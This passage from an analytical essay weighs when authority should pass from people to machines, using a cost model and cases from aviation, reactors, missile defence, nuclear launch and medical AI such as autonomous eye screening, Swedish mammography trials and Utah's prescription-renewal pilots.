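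In their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience instead of restricting what AI companies release, but they admit that the US government's record on resilience has been underwhelming. It requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, and decades of accumulated procedure have made the federal government bad at all three. The essay is mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but auditing and monitoring in hospitals or on railways would require the same abilities.

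### One set of precedents, two readings

The three override systems described earlier are consistent with both forecasts. People who expect human review to disappear can cite them as evidence that high stakes do not protect human authority. Within a few decades of McDaniel's rules, the Air Force had let a computer take control of an aircraft without the pilot's permission, and Airbus and the European Union's car rules also gave machines authority where lives are at risk.

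For Narayanan and Kapoor's side, the same systems show how little society hands over, and how slowly. The F-16's automatic recovery took 30 years to reach service, and the pilot can still cancel it. The system performs one manoeuvre. It has nothing to say about where the pilot should fly or whether he should attack. (Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so the F-16 is an analogy for their forecast and not a test of it.)

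Neither reading fits perfectly, because none of the three systems ended human review. Before the F-16 had automatic recovery, pilots flew the aircraft themselves and listened to warnings; they did not approve or veto a computer's pull-ups. The systems therefore show people giving a machine authority over their own actions, which differs from removing human review of a machine's actions. All three also leave almost no time for such review, which may explain the decision to give them authority better than the stakes do.

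### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law that most clearly favours Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk uses include sorting emergency calls, triaging emergency patients and running safety components in electricity and water supply. The people in charge must be able to:

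- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 gives people the power to override the machine but does not usually require them to review its decisions. A system can act without review as long as someone can stop it or reverse the result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where this requirement would be disproportionate.

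The Act therefore protects the ability to intervene but can't make anyone use it, so a hospital could comply with a stop button that no one has ever pressed. An article on negligence in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that it is wrong to assume the human overseer can intervene. It cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit, past a clearly marked safe route, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. Telling people about automation bias, as Article 14 requires, may not be enough to prevent it.

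Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval. The EU has kept the requirement, but Kulveit and colleagues could cite the delay as a sign that such rules weaken under pressure.

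Even then, Article 14 would not directly govern any of the three override systems. The Act excludes military systems such as the F-16's. Its definition of AI is meant to leave out software that only follows rules written by people, as Airbus's flight computers do. Cars fall under separate vehicle safety laws, and the Act only obliges the European Commission to take its requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws.

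## Whether high stakes or short time moved control to machines

The F-16, Airbus and car-braking systems all combine high stakes with very little time, so they can't show which of the two led people to give machines authority. If the stakes were the reason, machines should have the most authority where a mistake does the most harm.

Official advice has tended to favour keeping people in control. A US National Research Council committee on air traffic control recommended that computers do much of the information gathering and analysis, but that human controllers make nearly all the decisions. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, describes this advice and questions the principle behind it, that a person must always keep final authority. He thought verbal argument could never settle the matter and wanted models, simulations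 and experiments instead.

### Warning the driver or acting

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, modelled two driver errors. In one, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. In the other, the driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up behind. In the model, a computer monitors both the traffic and the driver, and it can misjudge either.

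In the braking case, a warning prevents the crash only if the computer recognises the danger, the computer detects that the driver isn't braking, and the driver responds in time. If the chances of these are 95%, 99% and 60% (invented figures), the warning prevents 56% of crashes. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver's response, so it prevents 94%.

The model almost guarantees that automatic braking does better than a warning, because it multiplies the warning's chance of success by one more probability, which can't increase it. Its treatment of false alarms is more informative. A warning and an automatic action are equally likely to be false, since both rest on the same judgment by the computer, but a needless warning annoys the driver while needless braking may get the car hit from behind. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. This works for automatic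 braking but not for warnings, because delaying a warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

A sensor can easily tell whether a driver is braking, but a computer has to infer a planned lane change from signs such as glances at the side mirror. Inagaki and Sheridan compared a warning with two kinds of intervention. "Soft protection" stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can push through it. "Hard protection" ignores the driver's steering for a while. Hard protection prevents the most crashes, but it also blocks safe lane changes when the computer is wrong.

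Inagaki and two colleagues had earlier tested both cases in a driving simulator. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more crashes than a warning. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so they can't have objected because it was unreliable. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, and resist one that stops them from doing what they want. This may also be why Airbus's limits have caused more argument among pilots than the F-16's pull-up. Inagaki and Sheridan propose letting the person take back control, as soft protection does.

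They conclude that machines sometimes have to take authority without asking, although the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control at all times. Their model compares the chances of preventing an accident but doesn't account for the harm of false alarms. It can therefore show that automatic action prevents more crashes, but not whether that benefit outweighs the harm of needless interventions.

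### A simple rule for acting alone

The rule below adds those losses. It is a simplified illustration and not a result from Inagaki and Sheridan's paper. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the alarm is right.
- *h* is the chance that the person acts in time.
- *L* is the loss if nobody acts on a real danger.
- *C* is the loss from a needless intervention.

If the person never acts on a false alarm and the machine's action always works, a machine that acts alone causes an average loss of (1−*p*)*C* per alarm, from false alarms, and waiting for the person causes an average loss of *p*(1−*h*)*L* per alarm, from real dangers that the person is too slow to stop. The machine should then act alone when (1−*p*)*C* is less than *p*(1−*h*)*L*.

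| | Slow person, cheap intervention | Reliable person, costlier intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alarm is right, *p* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the person acts in time, *h* | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Loss from a needless intervention, *C* | *L*/100 | *L*/20 |
| Average loss if the machine acts alone | 0.005*L* | 0.025*L* |
| Average loss if it waits for the person | 0.4*L* | 0.005*L* |
| Better choice | The machine acts | The machine waits |

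If *L* and *C* both become a thousand times larger, both average losses do too, and the better choice stays the same. Higher stakes strengthen the case for giving the machine control when *L* grows and *C* does not, so that a needless intervention still does little harm. They don't strengthen it if a needless intervention can itself cause a disaster.

The time available affects *h*, the chance that a person acts correctly. When half of all alarms are right, the machine should act alone if *C*/*L* is less than 1−*h*. A person with plenty of time might act correctly in 99 cases out of 100, so the machine should act alone only if a needless intervention does less than a hundredth of the accident's harm. A person with half a second will hardly ever act in time, so almost any intervention that does less harm than the accident is worthwhile.

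One of Inagaki's examples is the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew got a ground warning and immediately tried to climb, but they had forgotten to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, and the plane hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the brakes should retract automatically when the pilot applies maximum thrust, because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both at once. Intervening here has almost no downside (*C* is close to zero), so the machine should act even if the crew would usually remember to retract the brakes.

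### Rejecting a take-off

If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot must either stop on the runway or take off and return to land. The choice depends on a speed called V1, which the crew calculates before each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. Below V1 the pilot stops, and from V1 onwards the pilot continues because the aircraft might not be able to stop before the end of the runway.

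The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and close the throttles. At 130 knots, an aircraft covers 67 m every second. In an example from Code7700 (2019), a website for pilots, rejecting the takeoff two seconds after V1 adds 500 feet (about 150 m) to the stopping distance, enough to run off the runway.

Inagaki's model assumes that the engine alert can be false and that the pilot can misread the situation. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and a pilot may be unable to say whether the alert is right. Wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the circumstances. Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert for each way of dividing the authority, and found that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide:

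- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate.
- In between, it depends on the situation.

This is the clearest evidence in his work that time matters. The aircraft, the passengers and the failed engine are the same at both ends of the range, but the best decision-maker changes as time runs out. The stakes rise a little, because a faster aircraft runs off the runway with more energy, but authority moves to the computer because of the risk of hesitation.

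Inagaki also considered how to keep the pilot in charge at every speed. The usual message, "Engine failure", calls for stopping before V1 and continuing after it, so the pilot has to interpret it when time is short. He proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reported an experiment in which the new messages worked better than the conventional display, but decisions were still less accurate than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

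The captain normally still decides whether to reject a take-off, even though time is short and the stakes are high. A likely reason is that no single action is a safe default, since stopping is safe just below V1 but dangerous above it. A computer can therefore cause an accident by wrongly stopping or by wrongly continuing.

### Airliner collision alerts after Überlingen

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works without air traffic control. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. If an aircraft is too close, TCAS first points it out to the crew and then issues an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

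On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were flying towards the same point at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations and noticed the conflict late.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS alerts both crews to the other aircraft |
| 43 s | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
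| 36 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 s | The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, tells the Tupolev crew again to descend |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The rules were unclear about whether the Tupolev crew should obey the controller or TCAS, and German investigators found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided after one crew descended on a controller's instruction although TCAS had told them to climb.

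In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, changed its procedures so that crews must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Before this change, Inagaki had placed TCAS at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because it only suggests an action and pilots may disregard it if they are sure it is wrong. After the change, the system still only gave instructions.

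The time available explains the new division of authority well. A pilot is supposed to respond within five seconds, and at a typical climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, a five-second delay loses about 125 feet of height. With 25 seconds or more left, the aircraft can usually still climb far enough, so a person can fly the manoeuvre, but there isn't time for two crews to discuss it with a controller whose picture of the traffic is several seconds old. Obeying a false alert also causes fairly little disruption, because it usually moves the aircraft by only a few hundred feet.

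The deaths gave regulators a reason to change a rule they had left unclear after the Japanese near-collision. But the stakes of a collision were the same in 2001 as in 2003, so they don't explain why regulators gave the machine's instruction priority over the controller's. Since 2009 Airbus has also offered an autopilot that flies the TCAS manoeuvre, though the pilot can disconnect it.

### Reactors and the first half hour

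A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as pressure, temperature and power. If any of them passes a set limit, the system drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within a few seconds. The fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of full power, so other systems have to start cooling it. US design rules require the protection system to start both the shutdown and the cooling automatically. Operators can always shut the reactor down themselves.

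In many countries, designers also have to show that the plant would stay safe for some time (30 minutes in Germany) if the operators did nothing. Operators may act during this time, but the safety case can't depend on it. Engineers call this giving no credit for operator action, and it amounts to setting *h* to zero.

Estimates of human error support this. In a handbook written for the US nuclear regulator in the early 1980s, Swain and Guttmann put the chance that a control room crew has failed to diagnose an abnormal event at practically 100% after one minute, 10% after ten minutes and 0.1% after thirty. These numbers are largely expert judgment, but they show how much *h* depends on time.

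A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stands idle for a day loses about $1.2 million worth of electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion. By this rough estimate, the cost of a one-day shutdown, *C*, is about 1/160,000 of the cost of an accident, *L*. Suppose only one alarm in 1,000 would lead to such an accident if nobody acted.

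| Time the crew has | *h* | Average loss if the machine acts alone | Average loss if it waits for the crew | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.9 | 0.000006*L* | 0.0001*L* | The machine acts |
| 30 minutes | 0.999 | 0.000006*L* | 0.000001*L* | The machine waits |

The switch from machine to crew control falls between 10 and 30 minutes, close to the period in the real rules. The match is partly luck, because if one alarm in 100 is real, the machine should act alone even when the crew has half an hour. A reactor is therefore the case in which high stakes do favor machine control, since *L* is enormous and the loss from a needless shutdown doesn't grow with it.

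The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows the danger of people acting early. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and pumps started adding cooling water about two minutes later. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and reduced the flow, and about half the core melted.

More automation does not always make the response faster. In a computer simulation of the emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator tube, Inagaki and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. On average, the crew and computer finished fastest at level 6, where the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action. Mental workload was lowest at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator. A veto is useful in this procedure because operators have time to use it, whereas a driver in an emergency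 stop does not.

### Missile defence and Directive 3000.09

A radar 20 m above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 m above the waves from about 27 km away. At 300 m/s, the missile reaches the ship in about 90 seconds, and at 900 m/s in about 30. The US Navy's Aegis system therefore has several modes. Inagaki describes a manual mode, a mode in which the system does everything except press the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave the operator too little time to act.

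The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012, revised January 2023) sets US policy on weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

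The directive generally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons. It exempts systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that are "time-critical" or too numerous to handle one by one, if an operator supervises the system and can stop it. Exempt systems may attack only equipment such as missiles, not people. The exemption is close to the rule above, because it applies where people are too slow and its limit on targets is meant to reduce the harm from needless interventions.

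### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Limiting the targets to equipment doesn't help if the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no identification signal from it. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* that the battery was in automatic mode and fired when its commander ordered the launchers made ready.

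Such mistakes were likely because allied flights far outnumbered missile attacks. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. If the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. When the sky is full of friendly aircraft, shooting is no longer a safe default.

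The simple rule also assumes that the person never acts on a false alarm, but in the Tornado case the person did. If the person acts on a fraction *f* of false alarms, they prevent only the remaining needless interventions, so the left side of the rule becomes (1−*p*)(1−*f*)*C*. When *f* is close to 1, the person approves almost anything the machine proposes and adds little but delay.

The task force criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement and control because needless shots had turned out to be more likely and more harmful than the designers had allowed for. Incoming missiles were as fast as before, so crews had no more time to react.

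### The 2026 revisions

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive, until 3 September 2026, and called for annual reviews afterwards. The update was meant to revise the 2023 provisions described above.

In April, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, the doctrine describes a future shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor it. The doctrine says the speed of future warfare and US adversaries' AI may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions".

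Speed is the doctrine's main justification for giving machines authority. It is a good reason to let them intercept missiles but a weaker reason to let them choose what to attack, which commanders often do hours or days ahead. The distinction may soon matter more. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon, along with the drone or missile it directs.

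An enemy can also influence *p* in the rule. In a letter about the update, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from deliberately manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. The F-16's automatic pull-up system keeps the plane from hitting the ground, a task that involves no opponent trying to fool it, so its good record is weak evidence about this danger.

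### Nuclear launch

Humans still control nuclear weapons, so high stakes alone do not give machines authority. The time to decide is also short. A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine may take 10 to 15. After the warning has been checked and passed on, a US president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch before the warheads arrive.

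States have nevertheless said that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using them. Britain and France made a similar joint commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress included in the US defence act for 2025 the principle that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions.

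No treaty enforces these political commitments, and states can drop them quietly. In February 2023 the United States published a draft declaration on military AI that included human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November left it out. The Pentagon's June 2026 assurance about "critical operational decisions" is broad enough to include nuclear use, but it concerned the targeting doctrine and does not replace the explicit wording of 2022.

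Under the rule, high stakes don't favour the machine here, because a needless launch would probably start the nuclear war that the system exists to deter, which makes *C* about as large as *L*. If *C* equals *L*, the machine should act alone only if the alarm is more likely right than wrong, even when the person has no chance of acting in time. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

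The other assumption, that the machine's action always works, is also false. If it works with probability *e*, the right side of the rule becomes *p*(*e*−*h*)*L*. A pull-up prevents the crash, but firing back does not stop the warheads already on their way. It might destroy some missiles the enemy has not yet launched, so *e* is small but not zero. Almost any risk of a false alarm therefore outweighs the gain from acting quickly.

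A fast launch is useful mostly as a deterrent, because an enemy might be tempted to strike first if it expected to destroy the other side's missiles. The nuclear powers have mainly addressed this by putting missiles on submarines, which are hard to find and can fire back days later. Nobody then has to decide within minutes, so there is less reason to automate. The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter for use if its leaders were already dead. By most accounts, even that system passed the launch decision to officers in a bunker.

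### Time, safe defaults and authority compared

Nearly all the fields in the table leave little time to react, so short time can't be the whole explanation either. Machines act alone where people are too slow and a wrong action does little harm, but people have kept the decision where the only fast action is dangerous, even when they have only seconds to make it.

| Field | Time budget | Safe default action | Who decides |
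|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 about to hit the ground | About 1.5 s | Pull up | The machine, but the pilot can cancel |
| Car about to hit the vehicle ahead | About 1 to 2 s | Brake | The machine, but the driver can usually cancel |
| Engine failure near V1 | 1 to 2 s | None, because stopping becomes dangerous at V1 | The captain |
| Airliners on a collision course | About 15 to 35 s after the instruction | A small climb or descent | TCAS chooses and outranks the controller, and the pilot or autopilot flies it |
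| Reactor outside its limits | Seconds to minutes | Shut down and cool | The machine, without relying on operators at first |
| Missile attack on a ship or base | About 30 to 90 s | Shoot, but only if no friendly aircraft are near | The operator or the machine under supervision, depending on the mode |
| Warning of a nuclear attack | About 10 minutes, or days with submarines | Do not launch | A political leader |

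## Medicine, where AI can outperform doctors and there is time for review

A radiologist reading a mammogram or a doctor renewing a prescription usually has hours or days to check a computer's recommendation. Slow human reactions were the reason for letting the F-16 and automatic brakes act on their own, but they can't be the reason if hospitals and regulators stop requiring this check. Medicine is therefore a test of whether AI should work without human review because it made fewer errors than people in the cases researchers tested or counted.

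### AI alone, doctors alone and doctors with AI

Much of the current argument began in 2024 with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and the other half had only the reference works. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

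In the same year, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that each compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairing them improved the result where people were better than the AI and worsened it where the AI was better.

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI alone consistently beats doctors alone, a doctor who corrects it will probably lower its performance, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical tasks by 2030. Two of the four have a related financial interest: Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

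The table lists some comparisons of AI alone with doctors alone. The o1 figures come from *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). Emanuel and his co-authors cite the others.

| AI system | Cases | AI alone | Doctors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE | 159 simulated consultations | History-taking rated favourably in 85% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 377 complex cases, in writing | Right diagnosis ranked first in 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
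| Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator | 56 difficult cases, in writing | Right about four times as often as the doctors | Had no colleagues, textbooks or internet |
| OpenAI's o1 | Records of real emergency patients | Right or very close in 67% | About 50% to 55% |
| A voice assistant that adjusts insulin | Real patients with type 2 diabetes | Best dose after a median of 15 days | More than 56 days |

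Only the insulin trial let the AI affect anyone's treatment, and it had 32 patients. In the o1 study, led by researchers at Harvard and Stanford, the model read what staff had written about real patients, but its answers did not change their care. Written cases also make the task easier, because somebody, usually a doctor, has already talked to the patient and decided which facts belong in the record. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that doctors did as well as AI or better in a few recent studies, for instance with cases that had unusual features.

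Trials of doctors working with AI have become more favourable since 2024. In one, 70 clinicians used a system built for joint diagnosis. Accuracy was 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first, 82% for those who gave their own opinion first, and 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. In another, 92 doctors made treatment decisions on cases drawn from real patients, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it. In both trials the doctors with AI did about as well as the AI alone. But in a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model with European certification, doctors who used it on rheumatology case scenarios were faster but no more accurate, MedPage Today (2026) reported in September.

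Emanuel and his co-authors also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. This finding is weaker than their main claim, because if a doctor with AI does only as well as the AI, removing the doctor frees her time without saving any patients. The argument that review by doctors leads to deaths needs evidence that doctors with AI do worse than AI alone, and the more recent trials mostly don't provide it.

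### When a doctor's check lowers accuracy

A simple model explains why the same doctor can help one AI system and harm another. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. When the AI is right, the doctor accepts its answer with probability *s*. When it is wrong, she rejects its answer and finds the right one with probability *r*. Together they are right with probability *as* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Suppose a doctor accepts 90% of an AI's correct answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. If the AI alone is right in 60% of cases, her review raises accuracy to 70% (54% + 16%). If the AI is right in 90% of cases, the same habits lower accuracy to 85% (81% + 4%), because the better AI leaves her fewer mistakes to correct. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. Diagnosis is also harder than a simple veto, because she has to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one.

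People tend to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. This algorithm aversion appears in roughly 75% of studies on the topic and is strongest among highly trained experts, Medical Economics reports. People also accept wrong advice, and this error can be just as large. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Both groups were therefore less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, which is when a doctor's review is supposed to help.

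The doctor does add accuracy if she knows something the AI doesn't, such as how the patient reacted when she pressed on his abdomen. Studies based on written cases can't measure this advantage because they give the doctor and the AI the same text. How the two work together also matters. In the trial with 70 clinicians, the doctor and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the system then produced a summary that pointed out where they disagreed. The summary directs her attention to the points where at least one of them must be wrong, instead of giving her a finished answer to approve.

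### Eye screening without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI in the United States to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a general practice photograph the patient's eyes. If the result is positive, the software refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it is negative, the software recommends another test in a year, without anyone having to check the result.

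The developers first tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. They compared its results with the judgments of expert graders, who had more detailed images. The system detected about 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others. The FDA did not require it to beat an eye specialist. About half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, and for them the alternative to the software was often no examination.

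The manufacturer accepts liability for the system's results and carries malpractice insurance. This follows the policy of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, that developers of autonomous AI should be liable for it. The patient's doctor is therefore not liable for the system's reading.

The trial scored the software only on detecting retinopathy, so it could not reveal failures to notice other diseases. A specialist examining a patient's eyes for retinopathy may also notice glaucoma or a tumour, but the software does not look for either. The trial also did not follow patients long enough to show whether fewer of them lost their sight.

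### Normal chest X-rays in Europe

The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which issues a report without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal on a chest X-ray. It sends all other images to a radiologist, so the AI only has to recognise images that do not need a radiologist's review and does not have to diagnose anything.

Danish researchers tested the approach in 2023 on existing X-rays from 1,529 patients. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99%, while the radiologists' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in about 72%. The software would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal images.

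Without a radiologist's review, the software would have cleared 130 X-rays, 120 normal ones and ten with abnormalities it missed. About one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong, although only one of the ten missed X-rays had a critical finding. The images were old and radiologists had already reported them, so the study could not show what happens to a patient when nobody follows up on an abnormality.

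Even when the software is certified, EU radiation protection law makes a practitioner clinically responsible for every medical X-ray, including evaluating the result. A hospital that lets software sign the report still needs a doctor who answers for it, even if that doctor never looked at the image. The manufacturer can also be liable if the product is defective, and EU rules that apply from December 2026 explicitly count software as a product.

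### One reader instead of two in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce this to one radiologist for most women. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, the software scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones.

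Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). To find out whether they also missed more, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

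The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group 1.76, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That is about 82 cancers against 93. With numbers this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher in the AI group than in the standard group. The trial therefore shows, as it was designed to, that one reader with AI is not much worse than two readers, but it does not show that one reader with AI misses fewer cancers.

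Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% with standard reading to 80.5% with AI, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers and much less from missing fewer. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared later in the AI group. Some of the other extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced only after the two years of follow-up. Others may have grown too slowly ever to harm the woman, in which case treating them did harm, even though finding them counts as a success in the trial. But the AI group also had fewer interval cancers (those found between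 screenings) that were invasive, large or of more aggressive types, which suggests that at least part of the extra detection was useful.

MASAI removed the second opinion, but a radiologist still read every image. Responsibility stayed with that radiologist and the health service, and Sweden's patient insurance compensates avoidable injuries without requiring proof of negligence. But the radiologist also saw the AI's risk score. If the software gives a low score to an image that contains a tumour, no second radiologist reads the image, and the only one who does is falsely reassured.

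### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to remove the doctor from decisions about renewing prescriptions. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has processed renewal requests for chronic conditions there, under a state power to suspend its own rules for such experiments. Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

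A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Even so, the original list of 192 eligible drugs included both vitamin E and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding.

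The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduces review in stages. In October 2026 the state announced more pilots, including one in which Nolla Health's AI writes first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. The table compares the Doctronic and Nolla pilots. Nolla's numbers come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), and its conditions come from Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

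| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Condition for moving on | Consistent safety, with no pass mark in the contract | At least 95% agreement with doctors, and no patient missed who should not get the drug |

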